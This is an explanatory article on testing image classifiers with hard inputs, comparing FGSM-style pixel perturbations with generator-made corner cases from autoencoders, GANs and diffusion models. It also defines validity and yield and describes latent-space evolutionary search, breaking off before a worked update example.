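# Generating realistic hard inputs for a classifier: decoder-made corner cases, pixel perturbations, and the trade-off between realism and yield

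## Pixel perturbations and generated corner cases

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or one of the ten numerals for a scanned digit. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, which compute a score for each class and choose the class with the highest score. Developers train the network on labelled examples by lowering its loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. They then measure its accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training.

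Test accuracy gives little information about rare inputs. Suppose one digit in ten thousand has an unusual shape that the classifier always gets wrong. A test set of ten thousand digits will contain one such digit on average, and about 37% of such test sets will contain none. Each one that appears lowers the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. A larger and more varied test set would help, but Riccio and Tonella (2022) observe in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that collecting one that is representative and correctly labelled is often infeasible or extremely laborious.

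Evaluators therefore make hard inputs on purpose. One way is to take an image that the classifier already gets right and alter its pixels until the classifier's answer changes. This almost always works, but the resulting images would almost never turn up in ordinary use. The other way is to have a generative model (a model trained to produce new images resembling its training data) make a new image that is both plausible and hard. Many of these images are useless because the classifier gets them right, people cannot tell what they show, or they show something other than what the evaluator asked for.

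### The fast gradient sign method

The best-known pixel method is also among the cheapest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Szegedy and other colleagues had shown shortly before that a leading image classifier could go wrong after a change too small for the eye to notice, but finding each such change took a slow optimisation. FGSM takes a single step:

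x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, x' the altered one and L the loss for x and its correct class. The gradient ∇L holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Backpropagation, which developers already use to train the network, computes the gradient.

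Why should so small a change do so much damage? The answer is easiest to see in a classifier that is nothing more than a weighted sum. Take one that separates 3s from 7s in images of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means "7". To push the total down as far as possible while moving no pixel by more than ε, one darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel contributes ε times the size of its weight, all the contributions have the same direction, and the total shift is

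ε × (average weight size) × (number of pixels) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84

for an ε of 0.1 and an average weight size of 0.1. If the classifier converts its total into a probability with the usual logistic function, a total of 4 corresponds to a 98% probability of "7". After the shift the total is −3.84 and the probability is about 2%. No pixel has moved by more than a tenth of the range from black to white.

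Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel went up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.28 (0.1 × 0.1 × √784, if every weight has size 0.1). FGSM is more effective because of the direction of its change, and its advantage over noise grows with the number of pixels.

For this simple kind of classifier, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change within the limit ε does more harm. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one on 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the ordinary images to 99% on images altered with ε at 0.25. They argued that neural networks have the same weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

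Their results on larger models are dated but influenced later work. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, a deeper design of the period, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% with ε at 0.1. People can still read the MNIST digits easily at an ε of 0.25, because the images are nearly pure black and white and a change of a quarter of the range leaves ink and paper easy to tell apart.

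The same paper also tried training on the altered images along with the originals, a method now called adversarial training. This reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same strength left the error at 86% to 90%, as the arithmetic above would suggest. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

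The linear explanation has held up less well than the method itself. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested its central assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they consist of many flat pieces joined at their edges, and the strict form of the explanation requires an image and its FGSM version to lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lie on different pieces, and that a path in the FGSM direction crosses more edges than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict form. A weaker form can still be true, since neighbouring pieces may slope in roughly the same direction, and the first gradient may then remain a good guide over a short distance. Otherwise, it is hard to explain why a one-step attack succeeds.

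Attacks have since grown much stronger. The accepted test in 2026 is AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as an ensemble of four attacks with no parameters to tune. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses it, lists 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 under a limit of 8/255 per pixel, and 30 for the much larger ImageNet photograph collection under 4/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when more than 50 defended models were re-tested with AutoAttack, earlier evaluations proved to have often overstated their robustness by over ten percentage points. It also reports a separate comparison of 16 models against nine kinds of attack, in which accuracy against the worst of the nine fell below random guessing.

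### Noise that nobody meets

Errors found by perturbing pixels may not show how a classifier will perform in service. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves wrote that adversarial training uses inputs "that are unlikely to occur naturally". An FGSM pattern requires hundreds or thousands of pixels to shift together in a direction that depends on the network's weights, whereas the effect of dirt on a lens does not depend on them. Riccio and Tonella remark that such corruptions are difficult to observe in the real world unless the camera is malfunctioning, and they conclude that pixel methods suit security testing better than functional testing, which checks that a system does its job. They also object that pixel methods can only make small changes to images the evaluator already has, and so may be unable to reach whole regions of legitimate input. For example, if the test set contains no 9 with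 an open loop, adding faint noise to its images will not produce one.

In *Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing*, Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021) tested whether robustness to artificial noise brings other kinds of robustness with it. They used aerial images. Remote sensing, the analysis of pictures taken from aircraft and satellites, suits this test because networks trained on one part of the world are known to do badly on another, where roofs, weather and light are different. They trained networks to outline roofs on a dataset called AIRS, then tested them on AIRS and on images of the German town of Vaihingen from a dataset called ISPRS. One network had ordinary training, one had adversarial training with FGSM, and one had ordinary training with images from two further datasets. The attack changed each pixel by at most 2/255. Scores are the area where the predicted and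 true roofs overlap, divided by the total area they cover, in percent.

| Training | AIRS | AIRS, attacked | ISPRS | ISPRS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74 | 63 | 58 | 44 |
| With FGSM images | 72 | 68 | 62 | 54 |
| With extra real images | 85 | 77 | 80 | 69 |

Adversarial training made the network more robust to attack. The attack lowered the ordinary network's scores by 11 and 14 points on the two datasets, and the defended network's by 4 and 8. On the new region, though, the defence added only 4 points, while extra real images added 22, enough to match a network trained on ISPRS itself, which scored 80. The researchers conclude that robustness to attack and robustness to new places are uncorrelated. A handful of networks is limited evidence for that claim, and the network with extra images also had the highest scores under attack, although the attack lowered its scores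 more than the defended network's. Their second experiment, on detecting objects such as vehicles, separates the two kinds of robustness more clearly. One detector's score on ISPRS rose from 78 to 85 with extra data and to 80 with a defence. Under attack, the plain detector scored 66, the one with extra data 64 and the defended one 74. When the concern is unfamiliar terrain, images of more terrain therefore appear to be the better choice.

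### Where tampering is possible

Against this objection, some inputs come from people who want the classifier to fail. A spammer writes the message being filtered, and a malware author controls every byte of the file. In such cases it does not matter how rarely a harmful input would occur by chance, because someone will produce it deliberately. The evaluator therefore needs to know about the worst input an attacker could produce.

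This reply is right, but it does not justify studying small perturbations in particular. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines what real attackers can and cannot do. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must evade an automatic copyright check while keeping the match watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because the viewers are complicit and will tolerate it. A banned visitor trying to get past a face recognition camera can wear any disguise that still looks like a face. Spammers build their images from scratch. None of these attackers has to start with a randomly chosen image and keep every change invisible, and Gilmer and colleagues found no real product or service for which that was the natural rule. The weakest example is the literature's favourite, a stop sign subtly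 altered so that a self-driving car misses it, because it would be easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

They also point out that a limit on pixel changes is a poor measure of what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to people, but for most images it counts as a large perturbation under any of the usual distance measures.

So a pixel attack gives a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. A classifier that fails under tiny changes is certainly unsafe against an attacker, but one that withstands them may still be fooled by a crop, a disguise or a sticker. Gilmer and colleagues describe several sets of rules for attackers, including one they call "non-suspicious input", which allows any input that would look real to a person. An evaluator who isn't concerned with attackers would want test inputs that meet nearly the same condition.

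Specialists disagree about whether adversarial attacks are a real threat in remote sensing. Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues hold that they are not in most applications, which are neither safety-critical nor in real time, and that a physical attack would require very large changes on the ground. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018) calls the field a rich setting for such attacks, partly because an attacker can often know the viewing angle and type of sensor in advance. Knowing the angle helps because, in earlier experiments with vehicles, many adversarial objects made for one viewpoint stopped working from others. But the paper's own attacks were digital, with nothing built or painted on the ground. The first view seems sounder for mapping land cover, though plainly not for a military observer looking for hidden aircraft.

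### Generating the whole input

*Generating corner cases for crashtesting deep networks*, a paper in the French open archive HAL, proposes corner cases as an alternative to adversarial attacks. According to its abstract, adversarial attacks are almost the only hard samples researchers use to probe deep networks, but their additive perturbations are unrealistic for many applications, such as remote sensing. In a corner case, "the entire data is generated (not just a perturbation)", which the abstract argues makes it easier to constrain the data to be both hard and realistic.

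The abstract presents this as a proposal and gives no figures, and its first claim is now out of date. By 2022, Riccio and Tonella could compare five published test generators, two of which used generative models. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, notes that some researchers use "corner case" for any input that produces erroneous behaviour and others use it for rare combinations of input values. Here it means an entirely generated input that is both realistic and hard for the classifier.

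A second version of the HAL paper, *Sampling in low confidence area of a targeted model*, describes the method and its purpose more specifically. People need to check that generated test images are relevant and label their class, and this labelling is the main bottleneck in fields such as remote sensing, where raw data is plentiful. The paper proposes using a generative adversarial network (a generator trained in competition with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones) and sampling mainly where the classifier under test has low confidence, so that people spend their time on images that are likely to be hard. According to the abstract, this leaves out wrong answers given with high confidence. That is a serious limitation, because low confidence is an unreliable sign of error. The maxout network of 2014 was on average 97.6% confident in its mistakes on FGSM images, although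 those were not realistic inputs. A search confined to low-confidence regions cannot measure how often a classifier is confidently wrong about realistic inputs.

*Generating natural adversarial Remote Sensing Images* also studies how to generate hard images in the same field, but treats them as a security threat because people may base critical decisions on the analysis of remote sensing images. The technique can evidently help an evaluator find weaknesses or an attacker exploit them.

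All these proposals depend on a decoder, the part of a generative model that produces the image. A decoder turns a latent vector, a short list of perhaps twenty numbers, into a full image, which for a digit means 784 pixel values. It learns to do this from real images. In one common arrangement, a second network, the encoder, compresses each training image into a latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Training penalises differences between the original and the copy. It also pushes the latent vectors towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that a vector drawn at random from that distribution will usually decode into a sensible image. A small change to one of the numbers might slant the digit, thicken the stroke or open the loop of a 9.

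A search over a decoder's latent vectors, unlike a search over all of pixel space, stays mostly among images that resemble the training data. Nearly every combination of 784 pixel values looks like television static, and classifiers can confidently label static as a digit. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout network trained on digits. For 98.35% of them, the network gave some digit a probability above one half, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%. Someone searching all of pixel space for wrong answers would therefore find one immediately but learn nothing about digits. A latent search can also move far from any particular image in the dataset, which small pixel perturbations cannot do.

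Decoders do not always produce realistic images. Riccio and Tonella point out that the quality of the output depends strictly on the generative model and its training data. An evaluator who pushes a decoder towards images that the classifier gets wrong is also likely to push it towards regions where it produces poor images. Generated images also have a labelling problem that pixel methods largely avoid. An altered image can keep the original's label, on the assumption that so small a change leaves a 9 a 9. A generated image has no original, so its label is the class the evaluator asked for, and the decoder may have produced something else.

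### What counts as a failure

Suppose an evaluator starts from a seed, which is a latent vector paired with the class it should produce, here a 9. The evaluator varies the vector until the classifier answers something other than "9". A program would record a failure, but a person who looks at the picture may find one of three things.

The picture may show a 9, perhaps with a narrow loop and a bent stem, that the classifier has mislabeled as "4".

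Alternatively, the search may have opened the top of the loop in the 9, so that the image now shows a 4. The classifier's answer of "4" is then correct, and the only error is in the program's recorded label, which is still 9.

The picture may instead show a grey smear that no one would call a digit. A classifier with ten classes has to return one of them for any input, just as an animal classifier labels a photograph of a car as some animal. Since the smear has no correct digit label, the classifier's output is neither right nor wrong.

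An input is **valid** if people can recognise it as belonging to one of the task's classes. Riccio and Tonella similarly define a valid input as one to which a human who knows the field can confidently assign one of the labels. The misread 9 and the accidental 4 are valid, but the smear is not. An input is **label-preserving** if people judge that it still belongs to the class the generator was meant to produce, which is true only of the misread 9. A **confirmed failure** is a valid, label-preserving input that the classifier gets wrong. This definition is slightly strict because it would exclude the accidental 4 even if the classifier had made a genuine error by labelling it a "7".

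A **realistic** input is one that could plausibly occur in use, which is a stricter requirement than validity. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally modified picture of a dog, which people may still recognise as an animal though it looks extremely unrealistic. Similarly, a 9 made up of disconnected specks may be perfectly legible even though a pen would never produce it. Such an image can be a confirmed failure, but it is not a corner case. The same is true of many images altered with FGSM, where people can easily read the digit but no scanner would have produced the picture.

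**Yield** is the number of confirmed failures divided by the number of attempts, so it is meaningful only when "attempt" is defined. Suppose an evaluator starts from 200 seeds and renders 100 images from each during the search, for a total of 20,000. The search ends with 50 images that the classifier does not label "9". People judge that 18 of these are still 9s, 20 have become 4s and 12 are not digits. The 18 failures give a yield of 9% per seed, 36% per image shown to a person and 0.09% per rendered image. If 11 of the 18 also look like ordinary handwriting, the evaluator has 11 corner cases. FGSM renders one altered image for each original, so its 89.4% against the maxout network is a yield per rendered image, provided that people still read every altered digit as they read the original.

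## Choosing and training the generator

A search can only find images that the decoder can make. Evaluators have mostly taken their decoders from variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues built all three into one test generator and compared them in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024). A survey, *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), lists a fourth family, autoregressive transformers, which the comparison leaves out.

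### Three ways to train a generator

A variational autoencoder is the encoder and decoder pair described above. For every number in the latent vector, its encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single value. Training draws a latent vector at random from that range, decodes it, and compares the result x̂ with the original image x. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, set out the objective, which for one image comes to

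loss = ‖x − x̂‖² / 2γ + ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the two images summed over the pixels and weighted by a constant γ. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty summed over the latent numbers. It measures how far the encoder's range is from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single latent number, the penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. It rises to 4.5 if μ moves to 3, or to about 1.8 if σ shrinks to 0.1 instead.

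A test generator needs both the penalty and the reconstruction error. Without the penalty, the encoder could map each training image to a tiny region far from all the others, and the decoder would never learn to decode the vectors in between, where most of a search takes place. If the penalty were the only term, the encoder could minimize it by giving every image the same range. The latent vector would then carry no information about the image, so changing it would have no useful effect on the picture.

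After training, the evaluator can draw a vector from the standard normal distribution and decode it, or encode a real test image and start from the resulting vector, as Maryam and colleagues did. Random draws are a little riskier because the encoded training images do not fill the normal distribution evenly, so a draw can land where no real image lies. Byun and colleagues therefore trained a second autoencoder on the latent vectors of the first.

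A GAN has no encoder. Its generator turns random latent vectors into images, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make a competing network, the discriminator, more likely to classify those images as real. After training, sampling takes a single pass through the generator. Because training never compares an output with a particular photograph, blurring gives the generator no advantage, and its images are often sharper than an autoencoder's. However, training also doesn't require the generator to cover all the photographs.

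GANs lack an encoder, which is inconvenient when starting from a real image. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) point out in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* that a GAN offers no direct way to find an existing image's latent vector, whereas an autoencoder finds it approximately. A normalizing flow, a network made only of reversible steps, finds it exactly.

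A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a real image x, picks a step t at random and mixes in noise ε, as Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025), in *CORAL*, describe:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, which was the thousandth in their experiments. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise ε. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise, so each image takes many passes through the network.

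Maryam and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed image and passes the result to an autoencoder's decoder. For models of this type, "latent space" is ambiguous. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) applies the term to the starting noise, the encoded text prompt and the compressed image, which might measure 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers. The vector that Maryam and colleagues altered is the same size, so it does not compress a digit image of 784 pixels. The latent vectors of their GANs had only 100 or 128 numbers.

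### Where the expected label comes from

A plain autoencoder produces images without labels, so someone must label each one before testing. Conditioning on a class avoids this. During training, the network receives each image's class as an extra input, so the latent vector only has to encode what varies within the class, such as slant or thickness. To generate a 9, the evaluator supplies the class "9" and a random latent vector, and "9" becomes the expected label. Byun and colleagues conditioned both the encoder and the decoder this way. In Maryam and colleagues' study, the GANs took a class label and the diffusion model took a text prompt. Their autoencoders had no conditioning, so each generated image took the label of the encoded test image.

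Diffusion models usually have a further control called classifier-free guidance. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the condition and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

prediction = (1 + w) × (with condition) − w × (without condition)

A larger guidance scale w ties the image more closely to the prompt and makes the results less varied. Maryam and colleagues used a scale of 3.5 to make seeds and 1.4 to alter them, so the prompt had a weaker effect on the altered images than on the seeds.

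Even a conditional generator can produce an image that doesn't show the requested class, so someone has to check the images. Rare generator mistakes can still account for many of a classifier's apparent failures. Byun and colleagues generated random MNIST digits until they had 1,000 on which a classifier with 99.15% accuracy disagreed with the requested class, which took 300,256 images. People then rejected 337 of the 1,000 because the picture was not a plausible digit or had the wrong label. The generator was therefore responsible for a third of the apparent failures, even though it went wrong only about once in 900 images (or somewhat more often, since nobody inspected the images on which the classifier agreed). That share grows as the classifier becomes more accurate.

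Even when the search starts from a real image, the true class can change as the search moves away from that image. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability rather than a proven error.

### Costs and starting quality

Maryam and colleagues used one graphics card to train generators for MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They then made 100 seeds with each generator and counted how many the classifier under test labelled as expected. For ImageNet they did this separately for two classes, teddy bear and pizza.

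| Dataset | Generator | Training (minutes) | Rendering one image (milliseconds) | Correctly classified seeds, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 6 | 0.27 | 99 |
| MNIST | GAN | 9 | 0.7 | 99 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 405 | 961 | 87 |
| SVHN | Autoencoder | 93 | 4.1 | 66 |
| SVHN | GAN | 86 | 1.8 | 84 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 572 | 1,213 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 423 | 2.5 | 39 |
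| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 450 | 1.7 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 362 | 1,903 | 87 |
| ImageNet | Autoencoder | 2,521 | 11.9 | 14 teddy bear, 25 pizza |
| ImageNet | GAN | 21,600 | 20.7 | 85 teddy bear, 99 pizza |
| ImageNet | Diffusion | 30 | 1,946 | 87 teddy bear, 73 pizza |

The diffusion model's training times are not comparable with the rest. Maryam and colleagues started from a pretrained model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, and only fine-tuned it for five passes through each dataset. They used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training a small number of added weights. On ImageNet they fine-tuned it for only the two classes, whereas the GAN was trained on all 1,000 in 21,600 minutes, or fifteen days. At 30 minutes a class, fine-tuning the diffusion model for all 1,000 would take about three weeks.

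Rendering time matters more once the search begins. Their search allowed up to 250 rounds of 25 images for each seed, or 6,250 images. Rendering them one after another would take under two seconds with the MNIST autoencoder and almost three and a half hours with the ImageNet diffusion model. A search that succeeds stops sooner, but the difference still matters to an evaluator with a few hundred seeds and one graphics card.

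The search looks for a change that turns a correct classification into a wrong one, so only correctly classified seeds were useful. By this measure, the simple autoencoder does as well as any other generator on handwritten digits but far worse on photographs. The number of correct seeds also depends on the classifier. The CIFAR-10 classifier has a listed accuracy of 86%, so the diffusion model's 87 correct seeds are about what real photographs would give. The autoencoder produced only 39, even though its seeds were copies of real test images, so the copying must have destroyed much of what the classifier relied on.

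A high count of usable seeds isn't always a good sign either. The ImageNet classifier has a listed accuracy of 75% over all classes but recognised 99 of the GAN's 100 pizza images. Pizza may be an easy class, or the GAN may be producing pizzas that are more typical than real ones, when a tester wants less typical ones. For that class, people later accepted more failures from the diffusion model than from the GAN, although the diffusion model had started with fewer usable seeds. The procedure also drops every seed that the classifier gets wrong at the outset, and some of those may be good pictures that are already corner cases.

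### How generators fail

Autoencoders tend to produce blurry images because of the squared-error loss. Suppose that, given the latent vector, a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Predicting mid-grey gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while predicting black or white gives 0.5, so the decoder learns to output grey. Byun and colleagues found their CIFAR-10 reconstructions so blurry that people could not always recognise the objects. They left CIFAR-10 and a set of runway photographs out of their main experiment. Newer designs, such as the pretrained VQ-VAE used by Duan and colleagues, reduce the problem. A VQ-VAE is an autoencoder that replaces each piece of the latent representation with the nearest entry in a learned codebook.

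A GAN's typical fault, mode dropping, is harder to see than blur, because a person looking through attractive samples will probably not notice that whole kinds of image are missing. One explanation, which *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) reviews, is that training penalises an implausible image heavily and a missing kind of image only mildly. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) detected the omissions by running a network that labels every pixel with one of 336 object types on 10,000 generated scenes and 10,000 real ones, then comparing how much of each object appeared. A generator of church pictures produced too few people, cars and fences. When it reconstructed real photographs containing these objects, it left them out rather than drawing them badly.

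The usual automatic score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), can miss this. It compares the averages and spread of the features that a standard image network extracts from real and generated images, and lower scores are better. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) replaced all the ImageNet training photographs with generated ones, trained a classifier on them, and measured its accuracy on real photographs. Training on real photographs gave 73% accuracy, while images from an improved VQ-VAE gave 55% and images from BigGAN-deep, then a leading GAN, gave 43%. FID ranked the two generators in the opposite order, at 11.8 for the GAN and 38.1 for the VQ-VAE. These models are old, but the warning about FID still applies.

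Diffusion models drop fewer modes but can still produce incoherent objects, especially in classes with little training data. Rodriguez and colleagues trained them on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 aeroplanes and only 50 trucks. The network's representations of rare classes overlapped heavily with those of common classes, so images of the rare classes contained features of the common ones. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, one earlier method generated small tulips surrounded by too much grass, a background from the common animal classes. The overlap was much smaller in balanced datasets with equally few images per class, so imbalance seems to do more harm than scarcity. Because an average over all classes can hide the problem, the researchers also scored each class separately.

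Finally, a generator may copy its training images, which wastes attempts because a classifier trained on the same images will almost certainly get them right. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on small pictures of faces and found that good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training pictures. Copying began later, at roughly 300 steps per training picture, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and 9 million for 30,000. With a small dataset, there is therefore only a short interval to stop training after good images appear and before copying begins. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), copies made up 1% of the output by the end of training for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones.

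Stopping training just before the copying starts is not entirely safe either. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) reports an intermediate phase in which a model produces too many common features and too few rare ones. This happened with both artificial strings of symbols and photographs of faces, and FID did not detect it in the larger of two face models. For a tester, this phase may be worse than plain copying, because the images are new and look fine but have drifted towards cases the classifier already handles.

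### The coverage gap

All three kinds of generator are limited by the images they learn from, and better training does not remove that limit. Suppose again that one digit in ten thousand has an unusual shape that the classifier gets wrong. MNIST's 60,000 training images would contain about six of them. The classifier may well fail because six examples were too few to learn from, and a generator trained on the same images would have only those six to learn from too. If the training set contained none, neither network would have been trained on the shape at all.

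Generators also tend to under-represent rare cases that are in their training data. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier work on both GANs and diffusion models. Byun and colleagues' MNIST figures are consistent with it. After people had removed the bad images, 663 errors remained among 300,256 generated digits, a rate of 0.22%, while the same classifier got 0.85% of real validation digits wrong. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the error rates were 5.7% on generated images and 7.3% on real ones. The comparison is rough because the procedure skipped near-duplicate failures and so undercounted errors on generated images. Still, random output from these generators seems to have been easier to classify than real data, which is a good reason to search the latent space instead of sampling it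 at random.

The gap is less serious for rare combinations of familiar parts. In an experiment by Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, a model trained on 20,000 of some 6.4 billion legal strings learned to produce legal strings outside its training set. A digit generator may similarly combine an extreme slant with a very thick stroke even if no training image has both. It is much less likely to produce the crossbar that many Europeans put through a 7 if no training image has one.

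An evaluator who knows that a condition is missing from the generator's training data can add it. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, blurred half of the MNIST images and added noise to them before training a GAN, which then learned to produce both degraded and clean digits. They note that the generator and the classifier can be trained on different data. Adding conditions widens the search, but only to those somebody has already thought of.

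### Pretrained generators

A large pretrained generator is another option, since its training data may include cases that the classifier never saw, and it spares the evaluator most of the training. Yüksel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that outside data helps. They used normalizing flows to create extra training images for a house-number classifier with little data of its own. The classifier's accuracy was 81.2% without these images, at best 86.9% with a flow trained on house numbers, and 90.5% with a flow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no house numbers. They aimed to improve a classifier rather than test one, but the result suggests that useful variation can carry over from one kind of image to another.

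A pretrained model may not suit the domain. Maryam and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion did worst on MNIST seeds because it had been trained on colour images and had to adapt to grey ones. Stable Diffusion also learned its classes from captions, and the images people caption "pizza" may not match those ImageNet's labellers accepted as pizza. Fine-tuning brings the two closer but risks pulling the generator back towards the classifier's own data and reopening the coverage gap. Pretraining also makes generators harder to compare, because Stable Diffusion's lead on photographs may come as much from its extra data as from the diffusion method.

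A generator may also copy images from its training data. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced a non-negligible part of theirs, although *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) argues that copying is rare in large-scale training because it would begin only after an impractical amount of training. If public test images were in the training data, a "new" test input could be one of them. Results for a particular model also date quickly. In *DiffusionBench* (2026), which trained one diffusion design on top of many autoencoders, the older Stable Diffusion autoencoders performed worse than newer ones.

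### Checks before the search

Checking the generator before using it can prevent a long search through bad images. As a basic check on an autoencoder, Byun and colleagues encode and decode images it has not seen, then compare the reconstructions with the originals. Running the classifier on both sets is also useful. If accuracy is much lower on the reconstructions, as it seems to have been on CIFAR-10, the classifier is reacting to blur.

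The evaluator should also show people a random batch of unsearched images, with the requested labels hidden, and ask what each one is. The batch should use the same settings as the search, including guidance and any truncation (pulling latent vectors towards their average). If 300 images contain no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. That rules out a poor generator, but it would not have exposed the MNIST generator that made one mistake in 900 images and still made a third of the failures invalid. People therefore still have to check the failures later.

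To check coverage, one can count objects or attributes in real and generated images, as Bau and colleagues did, or train a classifier on generated images and see which classes it fails on in real ones. Ravuri and Vinyals estimated that the second test cost about 15 dollars for ImageNet in 2019. They also warn that a generator that had memorised its training set would pass, so a separate test for copies is needed. Bonnaire and colleagues find the two training images nearest to each generated one and call it a copy if the nearest is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With a pretrained generator, the test images need the same comparison.

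The most direct way to check whether a decoder can produce hard cases is to have it reconstruct real images that the classifier gets wrong. Any evaluator has a few of these, and can either encode and decode each one or search for the latent vector whose output is closest to it. If a 9 with an open loop keeps coming back with the loop closed, the decoder has probably never learned open loops, and a longer search of its latent space is unlikely to produce one.

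## Searching for inputs the classifier gets wrong

A good classifier correctly labels most images from a good decoder, so the evaluator has to search for latent vectors z whose decoded image G(z) is given a label f(G(z)) different from the intended class y. Researchers have used several search procedures, and the choice depends partly on access to the classifier. Some services return only a class name, while others also return a confidence for each class. An evaluator who has the network's weights can also compute gradients.

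### Sampling and keeping the errors

The simplest procedure is to draw a latent vector at random, decode it, run the classifier on the image, and keep the image if the predicted class differs from the requested one. This requires only the classifier's predictions. The images are as plausible as the decoder's ordinary output because the procedure doesn't push the latent vectors towards unusual regions.

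Byun and colleagues added a check for duplicates. When their program finds an error, it compares the new latent vector with those it has already kept for the same class and discards the new one if it is too close to any of them. Without this check, the list of errors could fill up with near-copies of one failure.

The search time depends on how often the classifier disagrees with the requested label. In their experiments, this happened about once in 300 images for MNIST and once in 12 for Fashion-MNIST. Collecting 1,000 disagreements took under six minutes for MNIST and about seven for Fashion-MNIST. The same approach can be impractical with a slower generator. Maryam and colleagues timed an MNIST diffusion model at about one second per image. At that speed, generating the same 300,256 digits would take about 80 hours.

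If people check the images, random sampling also lets an evaluator estimate an error rate, because failures turn up in proportion to how often the decoder produces them. The check is needed because conditioning the decoder on a class does not guarantee that the class is the right answer for the image. Byun and colleagues wrote in a one-page summary of their work that conditioning solves this problem "by construction", but people rejected a third of their MNIST failures.

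### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search starts from a seed that the classifier gets right and alters it repeatedly, keeping the alterations that bring the classifier closer to a wrong answer. Maryam and colleagues score each image x with a fitness function, which the search tries to make as low as possible:

fitness(x) = (confidence in the expected class) − (highest confidence in any other class)

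If the classifier gives a generated 9 a confidence of 0.90 for "9" and 0.07 for "4", the fitness is 0.83. A value near zero means the top two confidences are almost equal, and a negative value means the classifier outputs another class.

The search begins with 25 variants of the seed, each made by adding random noise to the latent vector. In every round it renders all 25, keeps the 10 with the lowest fitness, and makes 15 new ones to replace the rest. To make a new vector, it picks two of the 10 survivors at random and cuts both at the same random point, then joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. This is crossover. Mutation then adds noise to the result:

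z' = z + δ · ε

Each number in ε comes from a standard normal distribution, and δ sets the step size. Finally, if a number is outside the range observed during the generator's training, clamping moves it to the nearest limit of that range.

Here is one update for an imaginary decoder with only four latent numbers, a range of −3 to 3 and a δ of 0.1. The expected class is 9.

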